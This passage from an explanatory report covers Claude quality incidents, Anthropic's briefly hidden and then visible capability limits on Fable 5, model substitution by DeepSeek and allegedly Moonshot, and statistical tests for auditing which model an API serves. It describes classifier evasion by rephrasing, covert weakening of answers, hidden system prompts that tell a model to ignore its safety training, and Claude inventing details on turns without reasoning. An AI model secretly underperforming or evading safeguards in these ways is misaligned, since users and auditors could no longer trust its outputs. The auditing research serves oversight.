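| Requests sent to long-context servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4; complete on Anthropic's own service by September 16 and on Bedrock by September 18 | Sonnet 4 | Accident |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Accident |
| Missing top token | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Accident |
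| Default effort lowered to medium | March 4, 2026 | April 7 for Team, Enterprise and API-key users; April 22 for Pro and Max | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Announced choice |
| Earlier reasoning deleted every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Accident, in carrying out an unannounced choice |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | Unannounced choice |

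The three changes in 2026 affected Claude Code, Cowork and the kit that developers use to build similar agents. They did not affect the API, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have found nothing wrong.

### Complaints that the postmortem leaves open

The best-documented complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading files before editing them to editing first. InfoQ considered her findings a close match for Anthropic's three causes. However, she dated the start of the decline to February, and the earliest of the three changes came on March 4.

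Cherny disputed part of the analysis. In February, Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the screen, which also kept it out of the saved files, so a count based on those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But he also pointed to a real change on February 9, when Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn.

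In another thread, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions had run at high effort throughout. Claude invented details, such as a list of software packages, on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. The postmortem does not mention this possible cause. The five transcripts were chosen because they went badly, so they cannot show how common the problem was, but they make a fourth cause plausible.

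Other evidence of decline was much weaker. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for hallucinations, announced on April 12 that Opus 4.6's score had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score covered six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that people had simply grown used to Claude and started noticing its flaws, much as OpenAI's Peter Welinder had suggested about GPT-4 in 2023. This may have added to the complaints, but the postmortem shows that many had a real cause.

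Reddit users also found that Claude Code handed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only its detailed logs showed this. A person at the keyboard might notice weak work and correct it, but one commenter warned that in an automated process the error might go unnoticed until three tasks later.

### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks and releases changes to a small group of users first. In 2025, these checks missed problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty system could still score normally. Anthropic also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules made the search harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as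 feedback.

In 2026, many Anthropic employees were not using the public build of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026) disagreed. He had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

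A 3% drop is hard to detect even in the right conditions. Suppose Claude passes 70% of programming tasks with one prompt and 67% with another. If engineers run 500 separate tasks with each, chance will typically shift the measured difference by about 3 points, as much as the drop. To catch the drop four times in five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would need about 3,800 tasks per prompt. Running the same tasks with both prompts would reduce that number.

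After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating user reports. It also added a check for unexpected characters. On Hacker News, the programmer Mike Hearn criticized the emphasis on evaluations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). He saw no sign of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. Such a test might have caught the missing token, though it could also have missed a fault that came and went with the number of requests.

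Anthropic's 2025 remedies targeted its servers, but the next failures were in Claude Code, the program that sends requests to them. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API was healthy, but this did not help it find the bug in Claude Code. Its new promises addressed Claude Code more directly. More employees would use the exact public build, every system prompt change would go through a broad set of tests for each model, and changes that might reduce intelligence would get longer trials and a gradual release. Anthropic did not promise to notify users of every prompt change, but it reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

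### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic has denied more than once that it deliberately degrades its models. In September 2025, it wrote that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In its April 2026 postmortem, it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

Both sentences are compatible with all four accidents. They are also compatible with the length limits, since Anthropic meant to shorten answers and had seen no harm in its tests. The effort change is harder to classify because the company knew from its own tests that medium effort was slightly less intelligent. Its denial holds if "models" means the weights, or if a faster and slightly weaker tool counts as an improvement overall. A subscriber who cared only about code quality could reasonably call the change intentional degradation.

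The September sentence is mainly about motive, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic told Axios that the effort change had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power. But lower effort uses less computing power, and *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports a statement in which the company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. One commenter suspected that "latency" was also a convenient excuse for deleting old reasoning. The same change shortens waits and lowers costs, so it is not evidence of which one Anthropic wanted more.

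On March 26, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster during weekday peak hours, and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. This is consistent with the denial, because the change reduced how much people could use Claude, not how well it answered. It also shows that the company was willing to announce at least one unpopular measure to manage demand.

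The denial does not assure customers that Claude will perform as well next month as it does today, because an accident or a new default can make it worse without contradicting either version of the denial. The September version also does not rule out restrictions unrelated to demand, such as the hidden limits that Claude Fable 5 launched with that June.

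## June to December 2026: hidden limits and fallback models in Claude Fable 5 and after

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with several new restrictions. If a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered and the user saw a notice. If a request was about building advanced AI models, Fable 5 answered, but Anthropic weakened it for that request without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the hidden limits within about two days. It kept the visible fallbacks and later used them for other models.

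### One model under two names

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, mainly organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic explained in a footnote to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it gave the two models different names because their safeguards differ. But it kept the name Fable 5 when it replaced one of that model's safeguards later the same week.

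### The visible fallbacks

In its announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time. The company had made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner, and for now most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. It estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a fallback.

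The form of the notice depended on how a customer reached the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the switch was automatic and the user saw which model had answered. In the API, the request failed by default and the response gave a reason. If a developer turned on automatic fallback, the response recorded the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always switched and recorded an event in the session's log. These are all per-response notices, but a person is much more likely to see a message in an app than an event in a log.

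### The hidden limits

Anthropic handled a fourth subject differently. It called this subject frontier LLM development, which included work such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

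Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. A steering vector acts inside the model while it runs. At each step, the model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, h. The software adds a second list, v, which researchers have linked to some trait or skill, so that the model continues from

h′ = h + αv,

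where α sets how strong the push is.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one common form, the model replaces a large grid of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner grids. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million weights, while B and A with a width of 8 hold 160,000 in total. An add-on this small is easy to switch on for some requests and off for others.

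Anthropic gave these methods as examples and did not specify how it used each one. The method used affects whether Fable 5 was still answering. A steering vector or a changed prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but an add-on that alters the weights produces a different model, even if nearly all of the weights are the same.

Press reports often treated the two mechanisms as one. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for example, describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The rerouting was done openly, and the hidden restriction was a separate mechanism that did not involve switching models.

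Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Together, these figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If 0.1% of organizations made all the affected requests and used Claude as much as the average customer, 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would have received weakened answers. If they used Claude ten times as much as average, which is plausible for AI developers, the share would be 3%. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate, because affected answers were not marked.

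It is also unclear how much worse the answers became. Anthropic wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that it expected little effect on behavior beyond reduced effectiveness at this kind of work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic disclosed in the system card's model welfare section that early prototypes of the limits had caused repeated reasoning failures. By launch it had fixed this well enough that its measures of apparent distress did not rise, but it published no comparison of answers with and without the limits.

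### Anthropic's reasons

The company had explained in the card that it wanted to restrict this work because it worried about speeding up AI development, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equivalent safeguards. It acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban does little to stop the developers who are most willing to break it.

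Anthropic gave no reason for hiding the limits until people complained. In a statement preserved in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

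Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explained the reasoning for secrecy. An attacker who sees a fallback learns that a particular wording has triggered the classifier, and can keep rephrasing until the notice stops appearing. To compensate, the developer has to block many more requests, including harmless ones. On this view, secrecy interfered least with ordinary work.

### The objections

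Researchers who build AI models objected that they could no longer rely on Fable 5 for their work. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted Anthropic's right to openly restrict cybersecurity and biology but asked why it had not used the same kind of classifier for AI research. The inconsistency made him suspect that Anthropic was protecting its lead. He also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is by definition misaligned.

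Others focused on who would benefit. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, noting that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. If the limits worked, Anthropic would keep advancing while others slowed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" had strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restrictions would hinder medical research that depends on developing AI.

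The objection about competition applies equally to visible and hidden restrictions, so Anthropic's later change did not address it. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of restriction altogether, but Mowshowitz thought a company could legitimately stop customers from using its product to build a rival, whether for safety, commercial reasons or both.

Mowshowitz still thought hiding the limits was a serious mistake, because it would make far more people suspicious than it affected. If Anthropic altered 0.03% of requests in secret, users might worry about 3% of them. He argued that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm, since the worst result would be an answer from Opus 4.8.

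He also pointed out that every major AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects without telling users each time. The comparison is only partly fair, because a limit that comes from training is present whenever anyone uses the model, so repeated tests can measure it. Anthropic applied its hidden limits only to requests that its software selected, so a tester who did not know the selection rule could miss them.

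### What the general notice left out

Anthropic had given general notice of the hidden limits in a 319-page system card, including their subject, possible methods and estimated share of traffic. This was more than OpenAI disclosed about its safety router in September 2025. But in the launch announcement, Anthropic covered only the three visible fallbacks and wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. That was misleading for anyone affected by the hidden limits, because their sessions had no fallback either.

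Even a customer who had read the whole card could not tell which answers Anthropic had weakened. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks Fable 5 for 1,000 pieces of code for training models, and Anthropic's software weakens 100 of them. Half of the weakened answers are poor, as are 10% of the others. The engineer then gets 50 poor answers from the weakened group and 90 from the rest, so the chance that Anthropic weakened any given poor answer is about 36%. The engineer can't decide whether to rewrite the prompt, report a bug or use another company's model.

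A label on each answer would show users whether a limit had affected it, but it would also give attackers the feedback that Anthropic wanted to withhold. The company therefore could not avoid the harms of secrecy without giving up some security, and it accepted that tradeoff when it replaced the hidden limits.

### The reversal and the suspension

Complaints began within hours of the launch. Anthropic soon told Fortune and WIRED that it would make the safeguards visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and the API would return a reason for refusals. An Anthropic spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, which would be expected given its original reason for secrecy.

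On June 11, Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and noted the revision in a changelog at the front, unlike OpenAI, which has edited old release notes without marking the changes. But Anthropic removed the description of the hidden limits, including the 0.03% estimate, so readers now have to find it in articles that quoted the first version.

Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick change that addressed a key concern, but did not think the company had regained the trust it had lost. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved, but noted that some people would not believe Anthropic had stopped using hidden limits. They had no easy way to check, because an answer from Fable 5 without a notice looks the same whether or not the limits have been removed.

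Anthropic suspended both models on June 12 because of a US export control directive, when the visible version had only just come into use. It restored Fable 5 sometime before July 19, when a promotion described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* ended.

### Testing a product made of two models

The visible fallbacks created a different problem for people who publish test results, because a score for "Claude Fable 5" could now include answers from Opus 4.8. In the API, where most evaluators tested the model, a flagged question produced no answer unless they turned on the fallback. Claude Code switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task, as DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes.

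Evaluators could include the answers from Opus 4.8 or count every refusal as a failure. Let f be the share of questions that the classifiers divert, a the accuracy of Fable 5 on the questions it answers, and b the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the rest. The two scores are

with fallback: (1 − f)a + fb

with refusals as failures: (1 − f)a.

The difference between the two scores, fb, is the part that Opus 4.8 earned. When the testing company Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 supplied the other 37.62 points, or about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

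Both scores are correct. The higher one measures what a customer gets with fallback turned on. The lower one is close to what an API customer gets with the default settings, because a refused question gets no answer. Neither measures how well Fable 5's weights handle the diverted questions. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5, but outsiders could not test that model.

The score with fallback is so close to the Mythos 5 score because GPQA no longer separates strong models well. Anthropic calls the test saturated and plans to stop reporting it. When both models do well on a test, the blended score may differ little from the stronger model's score even if the fallback model answers many of the questions, but harder tests show more of the effect.

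| Test | Requests diverted or refused | Score including Opus 4.8's answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | About 40%, judging by the gap between the scores | 93.18% | 55.56% with refusals as failures |
| Vals Index (Vals AI's overall score) | Not given | 75.14% | 74.92% with refusals as failures |
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | About 8% of tasks | 64.9 | 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 alone |
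| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Anthropic) | 20.9% of trials | 84.3% | 88.0% for Mythos 5; 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | 22.0% | 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points. Fable 5 lost 3.7 of those points, even though only about a fifth of the trials switched models. Some of this loss may be chance, since each score comes from only 445 trials. The classifiers may also have diverted the tasks on which Mythos 5 had the biggest advantage, or Opus 4.8 may have performed worse when continuing work that another model had begun.

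Agents' Last Exam sets long tasks with checkable outcomes. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the diverted tasks, Claude's pass rate fell to 17.6%. Those tasks were apparently no harder, because GPT-5.5 scored slightly better over the whole exam (24.0%) than on the part that Fable 5 completed alone. The weaker model, or the change of model partway through, is therefore a better explanation for the drop than task difficulty. However, the published figures are not fully consistent. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted and all tasks counted equally, Claude's overall score would have been 21.0%, not 22.0%.

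These rates are much higher than the 5% of sessions that Anthropic estimated, but the two are compatible because benchmarks contain many difficult questions about science and security, while most people use Claude for other things. The Vals Index barely changed when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The GPQA result is the more useful guide for a company that works in biology.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, objected separately to Anthropic's requirement that all Fable 5 users let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. It declined to run its verified tests rather than hand over its private questions.

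Evaluators can split the results this way only if each switch is recorded. The original hidden limits left no record, so an evaluator who tested Fable 5 on AI engineering during the first days could not have separated the weakened answers from the normal ones.

### The fallback rules since June

Anthropic has since used fallbacks for its Opus models too. The table combines the launch rules with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

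| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier LLM development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Weakened answer, no notice | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, later rules | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Visible fallback to an Opus model | Visible fallback to an Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |

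Anthropic sets the safeguards according to what each model can do. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because the company considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks, while the stronger Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Opus 5 also switches to a fallback model less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The help article on Fable names versions 5 and 5.1 but not the current version, 5.2, so some of these rules may not apply to it.

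Suppose the tenant asks Fable 5.1 about keeping a dog and uploads a lease with an appendix on rat poison. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so the appendix could trigger a fallback that the question alone would not. If it does, Opus 5 answers, the tenant sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model. Opus 5 stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the tenant switches back to Fable 5.1, in which case the lease may trigger the fallback again.

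Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to the weaker model themselves. ChatGPT subscribers lacked this choice when OpenAI moved their messages away from GPT-4o in 2025. Users also pay Opus rates rather than Fable rates when Opus gives the fallback answer. Anthropic does charge for some requests in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development that it blocks before Claude produces any output. It says it wants to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards and to charge only where false positives are rarest.

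If API customers have not set up a fallback, a refusal arrives with a reason for stopping and the status code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. A program that checks only the code could record the refusal as a normal answer.

The rules can also change the answers customers get from a model whose weights stay the same. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, people who asked Fable 5 about biology started getting answers from a newer model. On August 6, Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and API, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow, so for a time the same question to Fable 5 could have reached different models depending on which company's service a customer used. Anyone comparing Fable 5's results from June and September would need the fallback logs as well as the model's name.

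### DeepSeek's redirection of V4 Pro

In September the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that it would retire its larger V4 Pro model, having just released V4.1 Flash, a small, fast model. From noon Beijing time on September 14, it would send every API request for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash until it released V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the company's changelog and reports that DeepSeek also notified customers by banner and email.

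DeepSeek's reason was that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own tests of performance, cost and speed. Customers would pay the Flash price, about a third of V4 Pro's for output and less than a quarter for input. Their software would also keep working, whereas their requests would have failed after an ordinary retirement.

Some developers would have preferred that their requests fail, or that they had more time to test the new model. One wrote on Hacker News that a company that has validated its work on V4 Pro may not want to begin testing V4.1 Flash in production. Another, who runs educational software, said that every new model follows safety instructions slightly differently and requires a new content review. Customers had about four days for testing, while OpenAI usually allows six months or more. If the new model failed their tests, they could not keep using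 V4 Pro on DeepSeek's service.

The notice was short but, unlike Anthropic's notice of its hidden limits, complete. DeepSeek's rule applied to every request after a stated time, so customers could tell from the time of a request which model would answer it. General notice can work well for a change like this, but it works badly when a classifier that customers can't inspect decides which requests to change. Even so, a researcher who finds "deepseek-v4-pro" in an old results file now needs the date and time of each request to know which model it refers to.

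### The allegation about Kimi

On September 10, in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of passing questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude. If the accusation is true, people who had chosen Kimi got answers from a competitor's model.

The fullest account is 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, published in Taiwan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. That is an average of between five and six requests per account per day, few enough to resemble ordinary use. Most requests went to Opus models, and Kimi showed the answers to its users. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and used Claude's reasoning to train its own models.

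Relaying differs from distillation in that Claude writes the answer while the user waits. Distillation happens before a model is released, and the trained model then answers by itself. A reviewer who tested Kimi during those ten days could have credited it with Claude's work. The effect on a review would depend on the share of Kimi's traffic that Moonshot relayed, and the reported figures cover only the requests that Anthropic identified.

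Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the allegation. DeepSeek, which Anthropic accused of relaying selected users' requests in a similar way, did not reply to an inquiry made outside office hours. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has called American accusations of large-scale distillation baseless in fact and law. The ministry was responding to US officials' claims about training, so its statement does not show whether Kimi relayed live questions.

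Anthropic is in a good position to know what reached its servers, but it competes with Moonshot and has an interest in the outcome. Moonshot's records would be needed to establish what Kimi's users saw. Publishing a model's weights would not resolve the dispute either. As 林 explains, outsiders can run published weights on their own machines, but they cannot tell from this which model answered in a company's app.

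Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that their requests would go to another company. For some customers, the exposure of confidential data was a bigger concern than the quality of the answers. In one case Anthropic described, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had given Kimi internal code from several firms, along with working access credentials, and all of it went to Claude.

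## 2025 and 2026: tests that outsiders can run

Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2025 and 2026 comes from the developers' explanations. In those years, researchers also built tests that need no cooperation from the developer. Some are identity tests, which compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model to check whether the service runs that model. Others are change tests, which compare a service's answers with its earlier ones to check whether its behavior has changed.

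A change test works on both open and closed models, but it cannot show that the earlier answers came from the advertised model. Gao and colleagues' 2024 test, based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), can be used either to detect changes or to check whether answers came from the advertised model. However, it is expensive to repeat every hour, and later work showed that harmless differences in settings can easily distort its results.

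### Ranking answers against the real model

Quantization is hard to detect from any single answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to tell four open models from their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead rank many answers against those of the real model. The tester sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to a copy of the real model on the tester's own machine. The tester then uses the copy to score all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks the possible tokens from most to least likely, and the test records the rank of the token that appears there. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a predictable answer scores near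 zero.

If the service's answer scores higher than 30 of the copy's 100 answers, its position is 0.30. When both run the same model with the same settings, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so over n prompts the positions should spread out evenly. The test sorts them from lowest, r₁, to highest, rₙ, and measures the departure from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

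With four prompts, positions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are perfectly even and give 0.02. Positions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, which chance alone would produce less than once in 100 tries. Such a result means the service's answers are consistently less predictable than the real model's.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test and replaced varying shares of the answers with those of an altered model. Averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, their test detected a 4-bit copy 64% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Gemma 2 9B. The MMD test's rates were 63%, 50% and 21%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. Detection rates were much higher, at 86% to 90%, for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training.

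On live services, the rank test found clear differences in Llama 3.2 3B at two hosting companies, Nebius and Novita, but not in Gemma at Nebius or Mistral at Hugging Face. The MMD test flagged the Mistral service every time. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After they restored the space, the test no longer flagged the service.

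Like the 2024 audit of Llama services, the method works only for models with published weights, and the tester's settings have to match the service's.

### Looking for answers that don't belong

Hosting companies choose temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A test designed for one particular combination may wrongly flag a company that runs the right weights. Allowing for more combinations makes small substitutions harder to detect, and a company could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when a quantized copy wrote 20% of the answers.

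*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a changed setting from a substituted model by how probable the answers are under the real model. A changed setting makes the whole batch of answers slightly more or less probable, whereas a substitute adds individual answers that stay improbable at any temperature.

The tester again needs the real model's weights. For each token in an answer, the real model computes the surprise, s, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. It also computes the average surprise it would expect at that position, H, and the variance, σ². The score of the whole answer is

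z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

In the lease sentence, "consent" has a probability of 90%, "agree" 6% and "refuse" 4%, so the expected surprise is 0.39. The surprise for "consent" is 0.29 below that, and the surprise for "refuse" is 2.83 above it. In an answer made up of 30 such choices, the real model would pick the 4% option about once. An answer containing the 4% option seven times and the 90% option otherwise would score 2.8, and one containing the 4% option eight times would score 3.4.

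API-TAIL tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of an unknown setting. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the tester runs the real model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and chooses a number that honest services would exceed at most 5% of the time in any of them. In one setup the threshold was seven answers out of 200.

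The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They inferred that the endpoints were honest from the companies' documentation and a short check of whether each one obeyed the temperature setting. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 6.9%.

The substitution trials mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the correct model. The table shows how often API-TAIL detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B.

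| Substitute and length of answers | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, short | 29% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another host, short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer, long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

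At a 10% substitution rate and 200 requests, API-TAIL's median detection rate across all 16 combinations was 99%. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank and MMD tests to tolerate the same settings, those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions tried. But in the last two rows, which describe a realistic case, the substitute is the previous release of the same model. It was the closest match in the trials, and in the worst case API-TAIL almost never detected it.

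An alarm also does not prove that a host has substituted another model. One Qwen host openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. The results also depend on which configurations the test lists as plausible. If the list had left out repetition and similar penalties, the test would have flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time.

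### Comparing choices of tools

Many AI agents return actions, such as a call to a calendar program, with little or no text to analyze. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these actions to identify the model. The tester gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, offers it several tools that do the same job, and records which one it picks. Training gives models stable preferences among such tools.

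The standard version has 20 tasks and repeats each 50 times, with the tools in random order. If the trusted copy picks tool a for task k with frequency p and the service picks it with frequency q, the statistic is, up to a constant factor,

T = Σₖ Σₐ (p − q)².

Suppose the real model picks Google's calendar 70% of the time, Microsoft's 20% and Yahoo's 10%, while the service picks them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The squared differences for that task add 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 to T. Shuffling, as in the MMD test, then shows how large T gets by chance.

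With 36 open models, AgentProv told apart all 630 possible pairs and never flagged a model compared with itself. Its main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms when the researchers added a system prompt but left the weights unchanged. In 15 such trials, AgentProv raised one false alarm, the rank test eight and the MMD test ten. A system prompt of a single space set off the MMD test for three of five models. Hidden prompts are common in practice. At 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, the number of input tokens differed from what the model's official format would produce.

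Of nine live OpenRouter endpoints, AgentProv flagged two, the rank test flagged seven, and the MMD test flagged eight. One of the two that AgentProv flagged, for Llama 3.2 3B, had about 25 unexplained input tokens, so a hidden prompt could be responsible. The other, for Mistral Nemo, showed no sign of a hidden prompt and failed all three tests, which makes it the strongest candidate for a real difference in the model. The hosts did not disclose what they were running, so outsiders cannot confirm the cause in either case.

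AgentProv is much weaker against partial substitution. When GPT-4o-mini secretly replaced GPT-4o for some requests, the test detected the substitution at 60% of requests but not at 50%. A company that diverted 10% of requests would probably go undetected.

### Resellers and coding agents

For closed models, a tester can check whether a reseller's model matches the one on the developer's own API, but this leaves the developer's API unchecked. AgentProv found no difference between nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter and the same models from OpenAI. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs," which offer models such as GPT-5 to people who cannot easily buy them directly, and found evidence of deceptive claims about which models some endpoints served. According to Wang and colleagues' account of that study, 45.8% of the 24 endpoints it checked failed the identity test, and one service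 sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

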